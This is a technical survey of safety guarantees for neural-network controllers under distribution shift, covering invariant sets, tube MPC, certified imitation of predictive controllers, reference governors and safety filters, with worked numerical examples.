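# Guarantees for learned controllers under input distribution shift: restricting and projecting inputs

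## Learned controllers, validated regions and what a guarantee means

A learned controller is a function fitted to data, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Learned controllers fly drones, move robot arms and steer vehicles. A language-model agent that reads text and then runs commands on a computer is also a learned controller. Developers test a controller on some range of inputs. Outside that range the network still produces an output, but nothing in its training ensures that the output is sensible. One remedy is to retrain the network on more data. Two others leave the network unchanged and control its inputs instead. Restriction keeps inputs inside the tested range, and projection moves an input that falls outside the range back into it. Whether either one yields a formal guarantee of safe behaviour depends on what moved the input out of range.

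### The control loop

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, set up the problem in the standard way. At time step k, a system has a state x_k, the list of numbers (positions, speeds, angles) needed to predict how it will move next. The controller picks an action u_k, a disturbance w_k such as wind also acts on the system, and the next state is f(x_k, u_k, w_k). Sensors provide a measurement y_k = h(x_k, v_k), where v_k is measurement noise. The controller computes its action from y_k and a reference r_k, such as a target position or a command. The action changes the state, and the new state changes the next measurement, which makes this a closed loop.

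"Input" below means what the controller receives, namely y and r. Control engineers often use the same word for u, which is always called the action here.

The validated region is the set of inputs or states on which someone has bounded the controller's error or behaviour, by proof or by test. It may differ from the region that the training data cover. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) count a state-action pair as in-distribution when its probability density in the training data exceeds a chosen cut-off, but they concede that the model may still be inaccurate there. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out that the field has no agreed precise definition of "out-of-distribution", so the term means little without a stated measure of how far an input is from the training data.

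### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a controller receives in operation and those used to train and test it. Three different events can cause one, and they require different defences.

In a **state shift**, the system itself moves into unfamiliar states. The standard example is imitation learning, where a network copies an expert from recorded demonstrations. A small copying error takes the system slightly off the expert's path, where the network has less data, so its next error is larger. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these errors can compound severely even when the effect of any disturbance decays exponentially, with or without the expert in control. It constructs problems on which every smooth, deterministic imitator has an execution error that exceeds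 the error achievable on the expert's own data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The demonstrations are consistent with two candidate systems, and any controller that copies the expert well enough destabilises one of them. In the paper's simulation, taking random actions or no action worked worse than the learned controllers at first but better by the end, because those errors did not accumulate.

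Controllers that commit to several actions at a time, or that randomise in ways that depend on the state, can avoid the bound. So can plain imitation when the demonstrations are spread widely enough. Restriction is relevant here because the controller's own actions produce the shift, so other actions could prevent it. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose makers collect data on slow, cautious flights and then let it fly aggressively.

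In a **sensor shift**, the same state looks different. For example, the drone's vision model learned from daytime images but the drone now flies at night, or someone has bumped the camera. Changing the route does not help. The clearest measurements come from vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports success falling from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Changes to the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position were among the most damaging, though the latter is a state shift. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one model's success rate fell by 78.8 percentage points, to 9.8%, when only the camera pose changed.

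*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) finds that seven newer models still keep only 50% to 65% of their undisturbed performance under perturbation. Noise in the reported position of the robot's hand cut the figure to 39% on average, even though the images and instructions were unchanged. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests eleven changes to a robot's hardware and set-up. Four of them alter the reported state or the execution of commands without changing the camera image, and training on visual perturbations does not help against these faults. A weakened motor changes the law of motion f rather than the sensor, so a proof holds only while the motor's effect stays within the allowance for disturbances.

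In a **task shift**, the command or the job is new. Sinha and colleagues imagine a household robot that is trained for the best average score across ten chores and sacrifices floor-sweeping to do well at loading dishwashers. Its high laboratory average is not useful to customers who mostly want the floor swept. Stable scores under reworded instructions need careful interpretation. *LIBERO-Plus* found the models it tested largely insensitive to wording, but further experiments suggested that they tend to ignore the instruction completely.

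### How strong a guarantee can be

Safety claims in this literature come in three strengths. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the closest published scale, writing each safety requirement as a function c of state, action and disturbance that must not rise above zero. At the highest level, c stays at or below zero at every time step. At the middle level, it does so with at least a stated probability p. At the lowest level, the design only encourages compliance, for instance through a penalty.

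A **worst-case guarantee** holds for every disturbance within a stated bound. It requires no assumptions about how likely each disturbance is, but someone has to supply the bound, and the guarantee no longer applies if a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, exceeds it.

A **probabilistic guarantee** holds with a stated probability for cases drawn from a stated source. Conformal prediction, which uses sample cases to set a threshold with a bounded error rate on new cases from the same source, gives this kind of guarantee. In Brunke and colleagues' definition, the probability applies to each time step separately, so 99% per step comes to about a 37% chance of no failure over a hundred steps if failures are independent. A distribution shift changes the source, so a probabilistic guarantee can lapse in the very conditions it was wanted for, unless it was proved for shifts up to a stated size.

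**Measured success** comes without a proof. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) is a careful example. It reports counts and statistical intervals for real-robot trials under a camera position that the model had not seen. A new training method raised success from 5 in 30 to 14 in 30 on a task with a headphone stand, and reached 30 in 30 on closing or opening a laptop lid. By the usual 95% formula (Wilson's), 30 successes in 30 trials are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%. The interval applies only to that camera position, so a third position would need its own trials.

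Encouraged compliance, the lowest level of Brunke and colleagues' scale, differs somewhat from measured success because a penalty in training is a design choice and only trials show its effect. In practice the two occur together. Schoellig and colleagues' overview of methods lists the guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error without a model of the system, as "none intrinsic".

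Guarantees of every strength depend on assumptions. Brunke and colleagues state that guarantees derive only from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formalisation. Sinha and colleagues, more pessimistically, regard provable safety as virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because designers generally cannot list everything in the environment that affects a learned component. That seems right for a drone over a city, but less clearly right for a machine with two or three state variables and a known range of loads. Much of the disagreement about guarantees is about which of these a given application resembles.

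### Why checking the present input is not enough

The simplest form of restriction checks one step at a time and allows any action whose next state lies in the validated region. It fails for a reason unrelated to learning. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes a drone flying straight toward a tree. At each step the next position is free of obstacles, so the check passes. Eventually the drone is so close to the tree, and moving so fast, that it cannot turn sharply enough to avoid it. Kang calls such states, where a crash has not yet happened but is inevitable, "irrecoverable".

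The same problem arises when a controller is restricted to familiar actions. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a controller can choose between two actions that are both common enough in the training data to pass the cut-off, but one leads to a state from which every available action is rare. A density check on the current step alone allows both.

The remedy is to look for a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) gives the exact definition for systems whose next state is Ax + w, where the matrix A and the disturbance w may each vary within known sets. Let X be the set of allowed states, and let F(x) be the set of all possible next states from x. A set S is robust positively invariant if every x in S lies in X and F(x) lies inside S. "Robust" means that the next state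 must stay in S for every permitted A and w. A system that starts in S therefore remains there at every later step.

To find the largest such set, we start from X and delete every state that has any successor outside it. This may leave other states with successors outside the remaining set, so we repeat the deletion until a pass removes nothing, by which point all irrecoverable states are gone.

This definition treats the controller as fixed and part of the dynamics. If the action has not been fixed, S is robustly controlled invariant when each state in S has some permitted action that keeps all successors in S. In *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, Rungger and Tabuada (2016) compute outer and inner approximations of the largest such set. A tube applies the same idea to a set that moves over time. It is a band around a planned trajectory that contains the real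 trajectory under every allowed disturbance.

### Restriction and projection

Restriction prevents inputs outside the validated region from reaching the controller, either by acting on the system or by limiting what it accepts. A drone that slows down where it has little data restricts its own future inputs. A controller that refuses an unfamiliar command also restricts its inputs, but it must still take some action, because a drone in the air still needs to be controlled.

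Projection replaces a point outside a set with a nearby point inside it, and its effect depends on what is projected. Projecting an action changes what the motors do. A safety filter is a module that does this, changing a proposed action only as much as needed to keep a safe continuation available. Projecting a command changes the task. The planner in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* comes close to this, because it handles reworded instructions before they reach the network that moves the arm. Projecting a measurement directly changes only the information the controller receives, and leaves the physical state as it was.

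### One system worked through

Take a system with a single number as its state:

next x = 1.2x + u + w, with w at most 0.4 in size.

Without control, the system is unstable because each step multiplies x by 1.2. The learned controller is u = −0.7x, and its developers have validated it for x between −1 and 1. Nobody knows what the network would return outside that range.

Inside the range, substitution gives next x = 0.5x + w. The next state's magnitude is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is below 1. So the interval from −1 to 1 is robust invariant, and if the system starts there, its controller always receives validated inputs. This worst-case guarantee assumes that the equation is right, w stays within its bound, and the controller reads x correctly.

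A subset of an invariant set need not be invariant. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 lies within the invariant one, but from 0.5 the state can reach 0.65. Only intervals with half-widths of 0.8 or more are invariant. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) stresses the same point for robot arms. For nonlinear systems, it is generally intractable to compute exact control-invariant sets, in which some choice of action can always keep the state. Numerical methods give approximations, and an approximation that is not exactly invariant loses the guarantee, even if it lies inside the true set. The paper instead uses broader sets that the state may leave for a limited number of steps, provided it can return.

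Projection adds a module that clips each reading to the range from −1 to 1 before it reaches the controller, so that 4 becomes 1. The controller then receives only validated inputs. For any true state x above 1, with a working sensor, the action is −0.7 and the next state is 1.2x − 0.7 + w. In the worst case that is 1.2x − 0.3, which is smaller than x only if x is below 1.5. From 1.4, the state returns to the range within nine steps. From 4, it rises to 4.1 even with no disturbance, and keeps growing.

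Suppose the real danger, such as a wall, is at x = 2. Then x = 1.8 is irrecoverable in Kang's sense for any controller whose actions cannot exceed 0.7. The system has not yet reached the danger, but under the worst disturbance its next states are 1.86, 1.93 and 2.02.

Clipping may even have done harm. It replaces an unknown action with a known one, but at x = 4 the known action is too weak. If the network continued its straight line beyond the validated range, the unclipped action at x = 4 would have been −2.8 and the next state 2.

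In the last case, a sensor shift, the true state is −0.5, well inside the validated region, but a faulty sensor reads 3. Clipping changes the reading to 1, which is a valid input but still not the true state. The controller responds with −0.7, the correct action for a state of 1, and the system moves to −0.6 − 0.7 = −1.3 before any disturbance. An adverse disturbance moves it to −1.7, beyond the magnitude of 1.5 up to which return is certain.

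| True state | Sensor reading | After clipping | Action | Next state, no disturbance | Next state, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.98 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | −0.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| −0.5 | 3 (faulty) | 1 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.7 |

The controller cannot tell these five rows apart.

Clipping cut the error here from 3.5 to 1.5, and it never moves a reading further from the true state as long as that state lies within the range. Under the straight-line assumption, the raw reading would have sent the state to −2.7. But the invariance argument holds only for small errors. If the reading is off by e, the next state can reach 0.9 + 0.7e in size, so e must be at most one seventh, about 0.14.

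Clipping also discarded the evidence that the reading of 3 was false. Under the assumptions of the proof, it had to be, because a system that starts inside the range cannot get beyond 0.9. A module that rejected the reading and applied no action for one step would have left the state at −0.6, or −1.0 at worst, which is still inside the range.

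## A neural network in place of a robust predictive controller

One line of arithmetic was enough to show that the range from −1 to 1 is invariant for the one-number system above. Systems with several states, and with limits on both states and actions, need a more systematic construction, and a common choice is model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, an MPC controller uses the measured state and a model of the system to search for the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective function over the next N steps while respecting all the limits. It carries out only the first action, then discards the rest and searches again from the new state at the next step.

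*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) simulates a chemical reactor with a time step of 0.1 seconds. The MPC's search for a single action took 0.71 seconds on average, longer than the time step. A neural network that imitated the MPC took 3 milliseconds.

The network imitates a predictive controller but runs faster. Unusually for a learned controller, engineers can compute its correct output for any state by running the original controller. The guarantees below come from bounding the difference between the two controllers' outputs and designing the original to tolerate that difference.

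### Planning with a margin

An MPC controller fails when no sequence of actions respects the limits. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, observe that limits and disturbances together can cause this. For example, a plan may run right along a limit until a disturbance pushes the state to a point from which no permitted plan exists. Their remedy is to plan with limits stricter than the real ones. Tube MPC is a way to work out how much stricter they must be. Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005) proposed a widely used version in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, and Raković and Mayne (2005) detail the construction for linear systems in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*.

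There are two copies of the system. The real one is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where x⁺ is the next state and w can be anything within a known bounded set. The nominal one, z⁺ = Az + Bv, exists only in the computer and has no disturbance. The controller plans a sequence of nominal actions v, then applies to the real system

u = v + K(x − z).

The second term is a corrective feedback that pushes the real state back toward the nominal one. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the behaviour of the error e = x − z:

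e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w.

The plan v does not appear in this equation, so the error between the real and nominal states does not depend on it. If K makes errors shrink from step to step, the equation has a bounded robust invariant set R. A real state that starts within R of the nominal state z then stays within R of it for the whole plan, inside a moving band z + R called the tube.

The method therefore tightens the constraints on the plan so that z plus any error in R stays within the state limits, and v plus the largest correction stays within the action limits. Raković and Mayne replace the matrix K with a more general correction, chosen by an optimisation that minimises the share of the limits taken up by R and the corrections. If no correction leaves any room for the plan, the disturbance is too large for the method.

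Suppose the system from the previous section, next x = 1.2x + u + w with w at most 0.4 in size, has walls at −2 and 2 and actions of size at most 1. With K = −0.7, the error follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w, and R is the interval from −0.8 to 0.8. The plan must therefore keep z between −1.2 and 1.2. Corrections can use up to 0.56 of the action limit of 1, which leaves 0.44 for the plan, and holding z at 1.2 requires an action of size 0.24. So a plan exists from every state between the walls.

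Without the corrective feedback, the error could reach 0.4 after one step, 0.88 after two, 1.46 after three and 2.15 after four, so no four-step plan could be guaranteed to avoid the walls.

### Why a plan still exists at the next step

If the controller has a feasible plan now, then one step later the real state lies within R of the plan's second nominal state, whatever the disturbance was. The controller can therefore form a new feasible plan by dropping the first action, keeping the others and adding one at the end. To ensure that a suitable last action exists, the method requires every plan to end in a terminal set, where a simple controller can keep the nominal state within the tightened limits indefinitely. The controller can use this new plan if its next search doesn't find a better one.

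This argument depends on an idea from Mayne, Seron and Raković, who let the search choose where the nominal plan starts, provided that the real state lies within R of that point. If the plan had to start from the measured state, the search could not always reuse the old plan, because the disturbance has already moved the real state off it.

The feasible set, which contains all states from which a plan exists, is therefore robust invariant. Raković and Mayne also prove that the state approaches R around the target exponentially fast. The state does not settle on the target itself because the disturbance never stops. *Receding-Horizon Control of Constrained Uncertain Linear Systems with Disturbances* (Chisci, Falugi and Zappa, 2002) studies the resulting trade-off between starting from as many states as possible and finishing in the smallest possible band.

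### The network's error as a disturbance

When a neural network replaces the MPC, its output at state x is the MPC action plus some error d. The physical system responds as it would to the MPC action with a disturbance d at the motor or valve. If the MPC tolerates any such disturbance up to a bound η, and the network's error is at most η everywhere in the feasible set, then a system that starts in the feasible set stays there at every step, because the error bound also holds at each new state.

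The network therefore never receives a state outside the feasible set, so its behaviour there does not matter. The controller's own actions keep the state where the error bound holds, which restricts the inputs without a separate module to monitor them. The starting state must also lie in the feasible set, because outside it the MPC has no solution for the network to imitate. The next section describes designs that check or correct the network's actions while it runs.

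Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can compound exponentially in imitation learning. That does not happen here, because the network's error is small at every state in the feasible set, not only on the expert's data, and the designers know the system's dynamics.

Tolerating the network's error uses up part of the margin. In the one-number system, an action error of up to 0.1 raises the total disturbance to 0.5 and widens R to the interval from −1 to 1. The plan must then keep z between −1 and 1. Corrections use up to 0.7 of the action and the error up to 0.1, which leaves 0.2, exactly enough to hold z at 1. With an error of 0.2, corrections and error together would need 1.04, which exceeds the motor's limit of 1, so the design fails for this choice of K.

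### Testing the error on sample trajectories

Hertneck and colleagues worked out this argument for nonlinear systems, and later papers build on their version. Their controller plans from the measured state, so the margin is zero at the first step and grows along the horizon. A plan made one step later has slightly more room at each future moment, which absorbs the latest error.

They also assume that some feedback law would make any two nearby trajectories of the system converge, which limits how large the margin can become. At step k, the margin reduces the limits by a fraction ε(1 − √ρ^k)/(1 − √ρ), where ρ measures how slowly trajectories converge. For the reactor, ε is 0.0022 and ρ is 0.9913, so the limits shrink by about 27% by the end of the 180-step horizon. Even an arbitrarily long horizon would shrink them by only about half.

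The reactor has two states, temperature and concentration, and its action is a coolant flow between 0 and 2. The robust MPC tolerates an action error of 0.0051, about 0.25% of that range. Hertneck and colleagues solved the MPC problem on a fine grid of states, found a feasible plan at 1.6 million of them, and trained a network with about a hundred hidden units on the results. Training does not ensure that the error stays below 0.0051, either at the grid points or between them.

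They therefore tested the network in simulation. Each test draws a starting state at random from the feasible set and runs the network until the state reaches the terminal set, where a simple local controller with its own proof can take over. The trajectory passes if the network's action stays within 0.0051 of the MPC action at every state along the way. Of 34,980 trajectories, 99.87% passed.

Hoeffding's inequality turns this observed rate into a statement about the true one. For p independent trials, the probability that the observed pass rate differs from the true rate by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2pt²). Setting this equal to 0.01, for 99% confidence, and solving for t gives

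t = √(ln(200) / (2 × 34,980)) = √(5.298 / 69,960) ≈ 0.0087.

Subtracting 0.0087 from 0.9987 leaves 0.99. So with 99% confidence, at least 99% of starting states lead to a trajectory on which the worst-case argument holds. The confidence refers to the reliability of the test that established this share of starting states.

Hoeffding's inequality requires the number of trials to be fixed in advance, but the procedure keeps adding trajectories until the test passes, which gives it repeated chances to pass by luck. This flaw is harmless here because the inequality is very loose for success rates near one. About 45 trajectories failed, and an exact binomial calculation puts the true success rate at 99.8% or more with the same confidence. Even after correcting for a thousand tests, the lower bound stays above 99.7%.

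The number of trajectories the test needs does not depend on the number of states, because the dimension does not appear in the inequality. Stronger claims need more trajectories, and certifying 99.9% this way would take about 2.65 million without a single failure. The two-state example already took roughly 500 hours on a four-core PC, though Hertneck and colleagues note that parallel computing would shorten this considerably.

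### When the starting states change

The 99% guarantee applies to starting states spread evenly over the feasible set. Suppose operators always start the reactor in the same corner, which makes up a twentieth of the set's area. The bad starts fill at most 1% of the whole set, but they could all lie in that corner and fill up to 20% of it, so the guarantee falls from 99% to 80%. If the corner is only a hundredth of the set, every start in it could be bad, and the guarantee falls to zero.

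If the new distribution makes no region more than r times as likely as the old one did, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of r. An engineer who knows the new distribution can also rerun the test with initial states drawn from it, but a change that nobody notices remains a problem.

This probability covers a whole trajectory, whereas the one in Brunke and colleagues' definition applies to each step. A trajectory counts as failed if the network's error exceeded the bound at least once. The proof then no longer applies, but the reactor may still have stayed within its limits.

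### Covering the region with training points

A worst-case guarantee needs an error bound at every state, including untested ones. A Lipschitz constant can supply this bound. If neither the MPC nor the network can change its action quickly as the state changes, a small error at one training point implies a fairly small error nearby.

*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind, assuming that the MPC's action has a Lipschitz constant over the whole state space. Nonlinear MPC often violates this assumption. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) replaces this assumption with a local condition and applies the method to a reactor with four states.

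The derivation takes three steps. Let x be any state and x* the nearest training point, at distance r. Moving from x to x* changes the MPC's action by at most L_MPC × r. At x* itself, the network differs from the MPC by at most the training error ε_D. Moving back from x* to x changes the network's action by at most L_NN × r. Adding these up,

error at x ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN) × r + ε_D.

For the error to stay within a total bound ε, every state must therefore have a training point within the coverage radius

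δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN).

In the four-state reactor, the states are the concentrations of four chemicals, each between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre, and the action is the concentration of one chemical in the feed, between 1.0 and 1.5. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen allowed a total error of 0.05, a tenth of the action's range, and a training error of 0.01. The constants were 3.1531 for the MPC and 3.5 for the network. Dividing the remaining error of 0.04 by the sum of the constants gives a radius of 0.0060. Covering the estimated feasible set at this spacing took 6,417,883 training points. At the paper's average solving time, computing the MPC action at all of them takes about 37 hours on one processor thread.

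The network easily met its requirements. Its largest error on the training set was 0.0014. Over 100 simulated runs from new starting states, 16,000 actions in all, its largest error was 0.00086, nearly sixty times smaller than the certified bound of 0.05. Neither controller violated a limit, and the network was about 35 times faster than the MPC. The bound is much larger than the observed error because it covers the worst case. Almost all of it comes from the Lipschitz terms, which allow for the MPC and the network to change in opposite directions at their maximum rates between training points.

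### How firm the certificate is

The theorem bounds the worst-case error at any state that meets its conditions. Whether the reactor's feasible set meets them depends on several numbers, some more reliable than others.

The network's constant of 3.5 is sound. Training adjusted the weights to enforce it, and the final calculated value, 3.4999, is a true upper bound.

The MPC's constant is less reliable because it comes from measuring the slope of the control law at 10,000 points, about as many as in a grid with ten points along each of four axes. The steepest slope in the sample can underestimate the true maximum but cannot exceed it. The low training error, 0.0014 against the permitted 0.01, leaves some margin. The bound of 0.05 still holds for a true constant of up to about 4.59, some 45% above the estimate. A steeper slope anywhere would invalidate the certificate, and sampling cannot rule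 that out.

The feasible set is also an estimate, based on a search that found feasible plans at 60,626 of 194,481 grid states. Neighbouring grid points are 0.02 apart along each axis, more than three times the coverage radius. The theorem guarantees that the state never leaves the true feasible set, but the state could still leave the estimated one and arrive where there are no training points. Lunardi and colleagues raised this problem for approximate invariant sets in general. In the simulations, all 16,000 states stayed inside the estimate.

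An MPC law consists of smooth pieces, with a different set of limits active in each. The theorem's remaining condition is that a training point close to x lies in the same piece as x. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen acknowledge that covering the set at radius δ does not ensure this, that the pieces can have any shape, and that a designer must choose the actual spacing of the training points by heuristics.

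How much this matters depends on how the control law behaves where two pieces meet. If the law only has a kink there, its slope is bounded on both sides and the derivation still works. A jump is worse because a network's output varies continuously. For example, an MPC steering around a post may go left from one state and right from an almost identical one, and the network cannot be close to both actions at once. The network can stay within 0.05 of the law on both sides of a jump only if the jump is no larger than 0.1, regardless of how many training points are added.

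The full closed-loop theorem also assumes that the noise is random with a continuous distribution and that the set of irregular states has zero volume. The system then has zero probability of landing on an irregular state, so the guarantee holds "almost surely". For practical purposes this is as good as certainty, provided that the other conditions hold. However, the proof behind the word "certified" in the paper's title uses estimated numbers.

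### Computing the worst error exactly

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compute the largest difference between the network and the MPC without using sampling or slopes. Their networks use ReLU units, which output either zero or their weighted sum, whichever is larger, so each unit is linear once we know whether it is on or off. The action of an MPC with a linear model and a quadratic cost is also linear once we know which limits are active. With a yes-or-no variable for each unit and each limit, the search for the state where the two controllers differ most becomes a mixed-integer linear programme. Standard solvers find its exact optimum by ruling out large groups of combinations of these variables at a time.

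Their example is a power converter with two states, current and voltage. They designed a tube MPC to tolerate an action error of up to 0.1, then trained a network with two layers of 50 units on 5,000 samples. They computed the network's worst error over the whole feasible set, which was 0.073. Since this is below 0.1, the network respects all limits and brings the state into the band around the target from every state where the MPC has a plan.

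This guarantee is the cleanest in the section. Five thousand samples were enough because the proof does not depend on them. They are only used to train a good network, which the solver then checks everywhere.

It also has the narrowest scope. The model must be linear, so neither of the two reactors qualifies without simplification, and the converter's model is a linear approximation of the hardware. In the worst case, the solver's computation grows exponentially with the number of units and limits. Schwan and colleagues ran a network on a real converter 10,000 times per second, but it copied an ordinary MPC without a disturbance margin, with a worst error of 0.24. To prove the network's stability, they had to solve a harder kind of optimisation problem, and they obtained only a loose outer bound and a very cautious inner bound on the region where the proof holds.

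| Source | System | Training points | Allowed action error | Evidence for the error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues | Reactor, 2 states | 1.6 million | 0.0051 | 34,980 test trajectories |
| Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen | Reactor, 4 states | 6,417,883 | 0.05 | Coverage, with an estimated slope and feasible set |
| Schwan and colleagues | Converter, 2 states | 5,000 | 0.1 | Exact worst case, linear model only |

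### More states

Coverage becomes impractical as the number of states grows, because covering a region of width R with points at spacing δ takes on the order of (R/δ)^n points for n states. In the four-state reactor, R/δ is 0.4 / 0.0060, or about 67, which gives roughly 20 million points. This is the same order of magnitude as the 6.4 million points that the actual design needed for a feasible set smaller than the full box.

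A drone that can move and turn freely has twelve states: three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of turn. With the same ratio, its controller would need about 7.5 × 10²¹ training points, which would take around five trillion years to compute at the reactor's 21 milliseconds per point. For a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image, with each pixel as one dimension, the number of points has more than 1,800 digits. A proof for a camera-based controller therefore has to cover the physical states behind the images rather than the images, as a later section explains.

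Better training can reduce the number of points needed. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues trained networks to match the slope of the MPC law as well as its value, which lowered both the training error and the network's Lipschitz constant in a pendulum simulation. Both reductions widen the coverage radius. Doubling the radius divides the number of points by 16 for four states and by about 4,000 for twelve, but twelve states still require more than 10¹⁸ points. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen propose splitting the region into parts with their own constants, or sampling mainly along the trajectories the system follows. The second approach would give up uniform coverage, so it would need a separate argument that the system stays near those trajectories.

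### What the margin costs

A designer can also widen the radius by allowing a larger error, but the MPC must then plan with a larger margin. The 2026 design uses no corrective feedback in its plans. It assumes that an error can grow by the factor L at every step, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the system's own motion, so the margin after n steps is

(L^n − 1)/(L − 1) × (effect of one step's error and noise).

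For the four-state reactor, L is 1.11 and the prediction horizon is ten steps. At the last step before the terminal set, the formula shrinks the permitted range of each concentration by about 25%. Raising the allowed error from 0.05 to 0.09 would double the coverage radius and, other things equal, cut the training set to about 400,000 points. It would also shrink each of the four ranges by 39% instead of 25%.

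In the paper's second example, a drone that moves only up and down, the margin grows quickly. The drone's two states are height, with a permitted range of 60 metres, and speed, with a permitted range of 50 metres per second. The network's thrust may be wrong by up to 3 newtons out of a range of 60. L is only 1.05, but the plan covers 30 steps of 0.05 seconds. By the last step, the margin is about 9.4 on each side, which removes roughly 31% of the height range and 37% of the speed range. The last part of every plan must fit into less than half of the original area. If the plan extended to the 46th step, 2.3 seconds ahead, the margin would use up the whole speed range and no plan could exist.

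These losses come more from how the method propagates errors than from the network. Hertneck and colleagues looked 180 steps ahead and lost only about 27%, because they could show that some feedback makes trajectories converge. They calculated that an earlier method based on Lipschitz constants would have required the network's error to stay below 10⁻⁴¹ on the same reactor. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen name corrective feedback as a possible improvement, but point out that it helps only with a proof that the errors shrink under it.

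### Changes in the plant, the sensors and the target

All of these proofs fully cover state shift within the feasible set. They cover other shifts only up to the allowance made in the design. For the four-state reactor, that allowance is 0.001 moles per litre per step for everything the model leaves out. If an ageing catalyst changes the reaction by more than this, the proof no longer applies, even if the network still copies the MPC perfectly.

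A sensor shift uses up the margin faster. A sensor misreading can change the network's action by up to 3.5 times the size of the misreading. The network's certified error is at most 0.0414 and the limit is 0.05, which leaves a margin of 0.0086. This covers a misreading of about 0.0025 moles per litre, or 0.6% of the range the sensor has to measure.

The target is also fixed. The controller always steers the four-state reactor towards 0.25 moles per litre of each chemical, and a new target would require a new MPC law for the network to copy. A designer could make the target an additional input to the network, but each number in the target would then add a dimension to the region that the training points must cover. With the reactor's ratio, each added dimension multiplies the number of training points by about 67.

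## Changing commands and actions so that the state stays in the region

The controllers in the previous section steer towards one fixed target, and each number added to the target would multiply the size of the training set. It takes less work to leave the controller unchanged and adjust each new command before it reaches the controller, as a reference governor does. A safety filter adjusts the controller's actions instead. Neither method requires analysing the network's weights. The governor needs a description of how the controller behaves inside the validated region, whereas a safety filter works with any controller, good or bad.

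### Moving the command

Let r(t) be the command that an operator requests at step t, and v(t) the command that the governor passes on to the controller. The governor computes

v(t) = v(t−1) + k(r(t) − v(t−1)),

where k is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which the current state and the new command together lie in an admissible set. With k = 1 the request goes through unchanged, and with k = 0 the controller keeps its previous command.

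The admissible set contains every pair (x, v) for which holding the command at v forever would keep the state and the action within their limits at every later step, under every allowed disturbance. Gilbert and Tan worked out the theory of such sets in 1991.

Take the one-number system again, next x = 1.2x + u + w with w at most 0.4 in size, walls at −2 and 2, and actions of size at most 1. Suppose the learned controller now accepts a command v, and its developers have validated that it computes u = −0.7x + 0.5v for states between the walls and commands between −1.2 and 1.2. The next state is then 0.5x + 0.5v + w, so without disturbances the state settles at v. The admissible set consists of all pairs for which

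- x is between −2 and 2,
- v is between −1.2 and 1.2, and
- the action −0.7x + 0.5v is between −1 and 1.

Disturbances can hold the state up to 0.8 away from the command v, so v must stay at least 0.8 from the walls. If a pair meets the three conditions and v stays the same, the next state has magnitude at most 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2. The next action is half the current action minus 0.1v minus 0.7w, so its magnitude is at most 0.5 + 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.9. The next pair therefore meets the conditions too.

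Now suppose the state and the previous command are both −1 and the operator requests 2, which is at the wall. This command lies outside the validated region, and even the straight-line formula would give an action of 1.7, above the maximum of 1. The largest admissible command is 0.6, which uses the full action of 1, so the governor sets k = 0.53. Without a disturbance, the state moves to −0.2. At the next step the governor can raise the command to its limit of 1.2. After that, k stays at 0 while the operator keeps requesting 2.

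The value k = 0 is always available. If holding the command at v(t) keeps the system within its limits at every step from t onward, it also does so from t+1 onward. The new state and the old command therefore form an admissible pair, regardless of the disturbance. By induction, a system that starts with an admissible pair always stays within its limits, whatever the operator requests.

After the first step, the governor also reaches any constant request between −1.2 and 1.2 within twelve steps. It can do this because holding the command leaves at least 0.1 of the action limit unused at the next step, which lets v move by at least 0.2.

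This guarantee covers the worst case under a task shift, but it is obtained by changing the task, so the system stays around 1.2 when the operator wanted 2. It also depends on the formula for the controller. If the network's output can differ from the formula by up to 0.1, the designer must treat the difference as a disturbance, as in the previous section, and the permitted commands shrink to the range from −1 to 1.

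### Changing the action as little as possible

In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues define an ideal filter as one that, over all future time, keeps the state within its limits while minimising the total difference between proposed and executed actions. Nobody can build it, because the controller's future proposals are unknown. Practical filters take the current proposal and change it just enough to keep the state in an invariant set.

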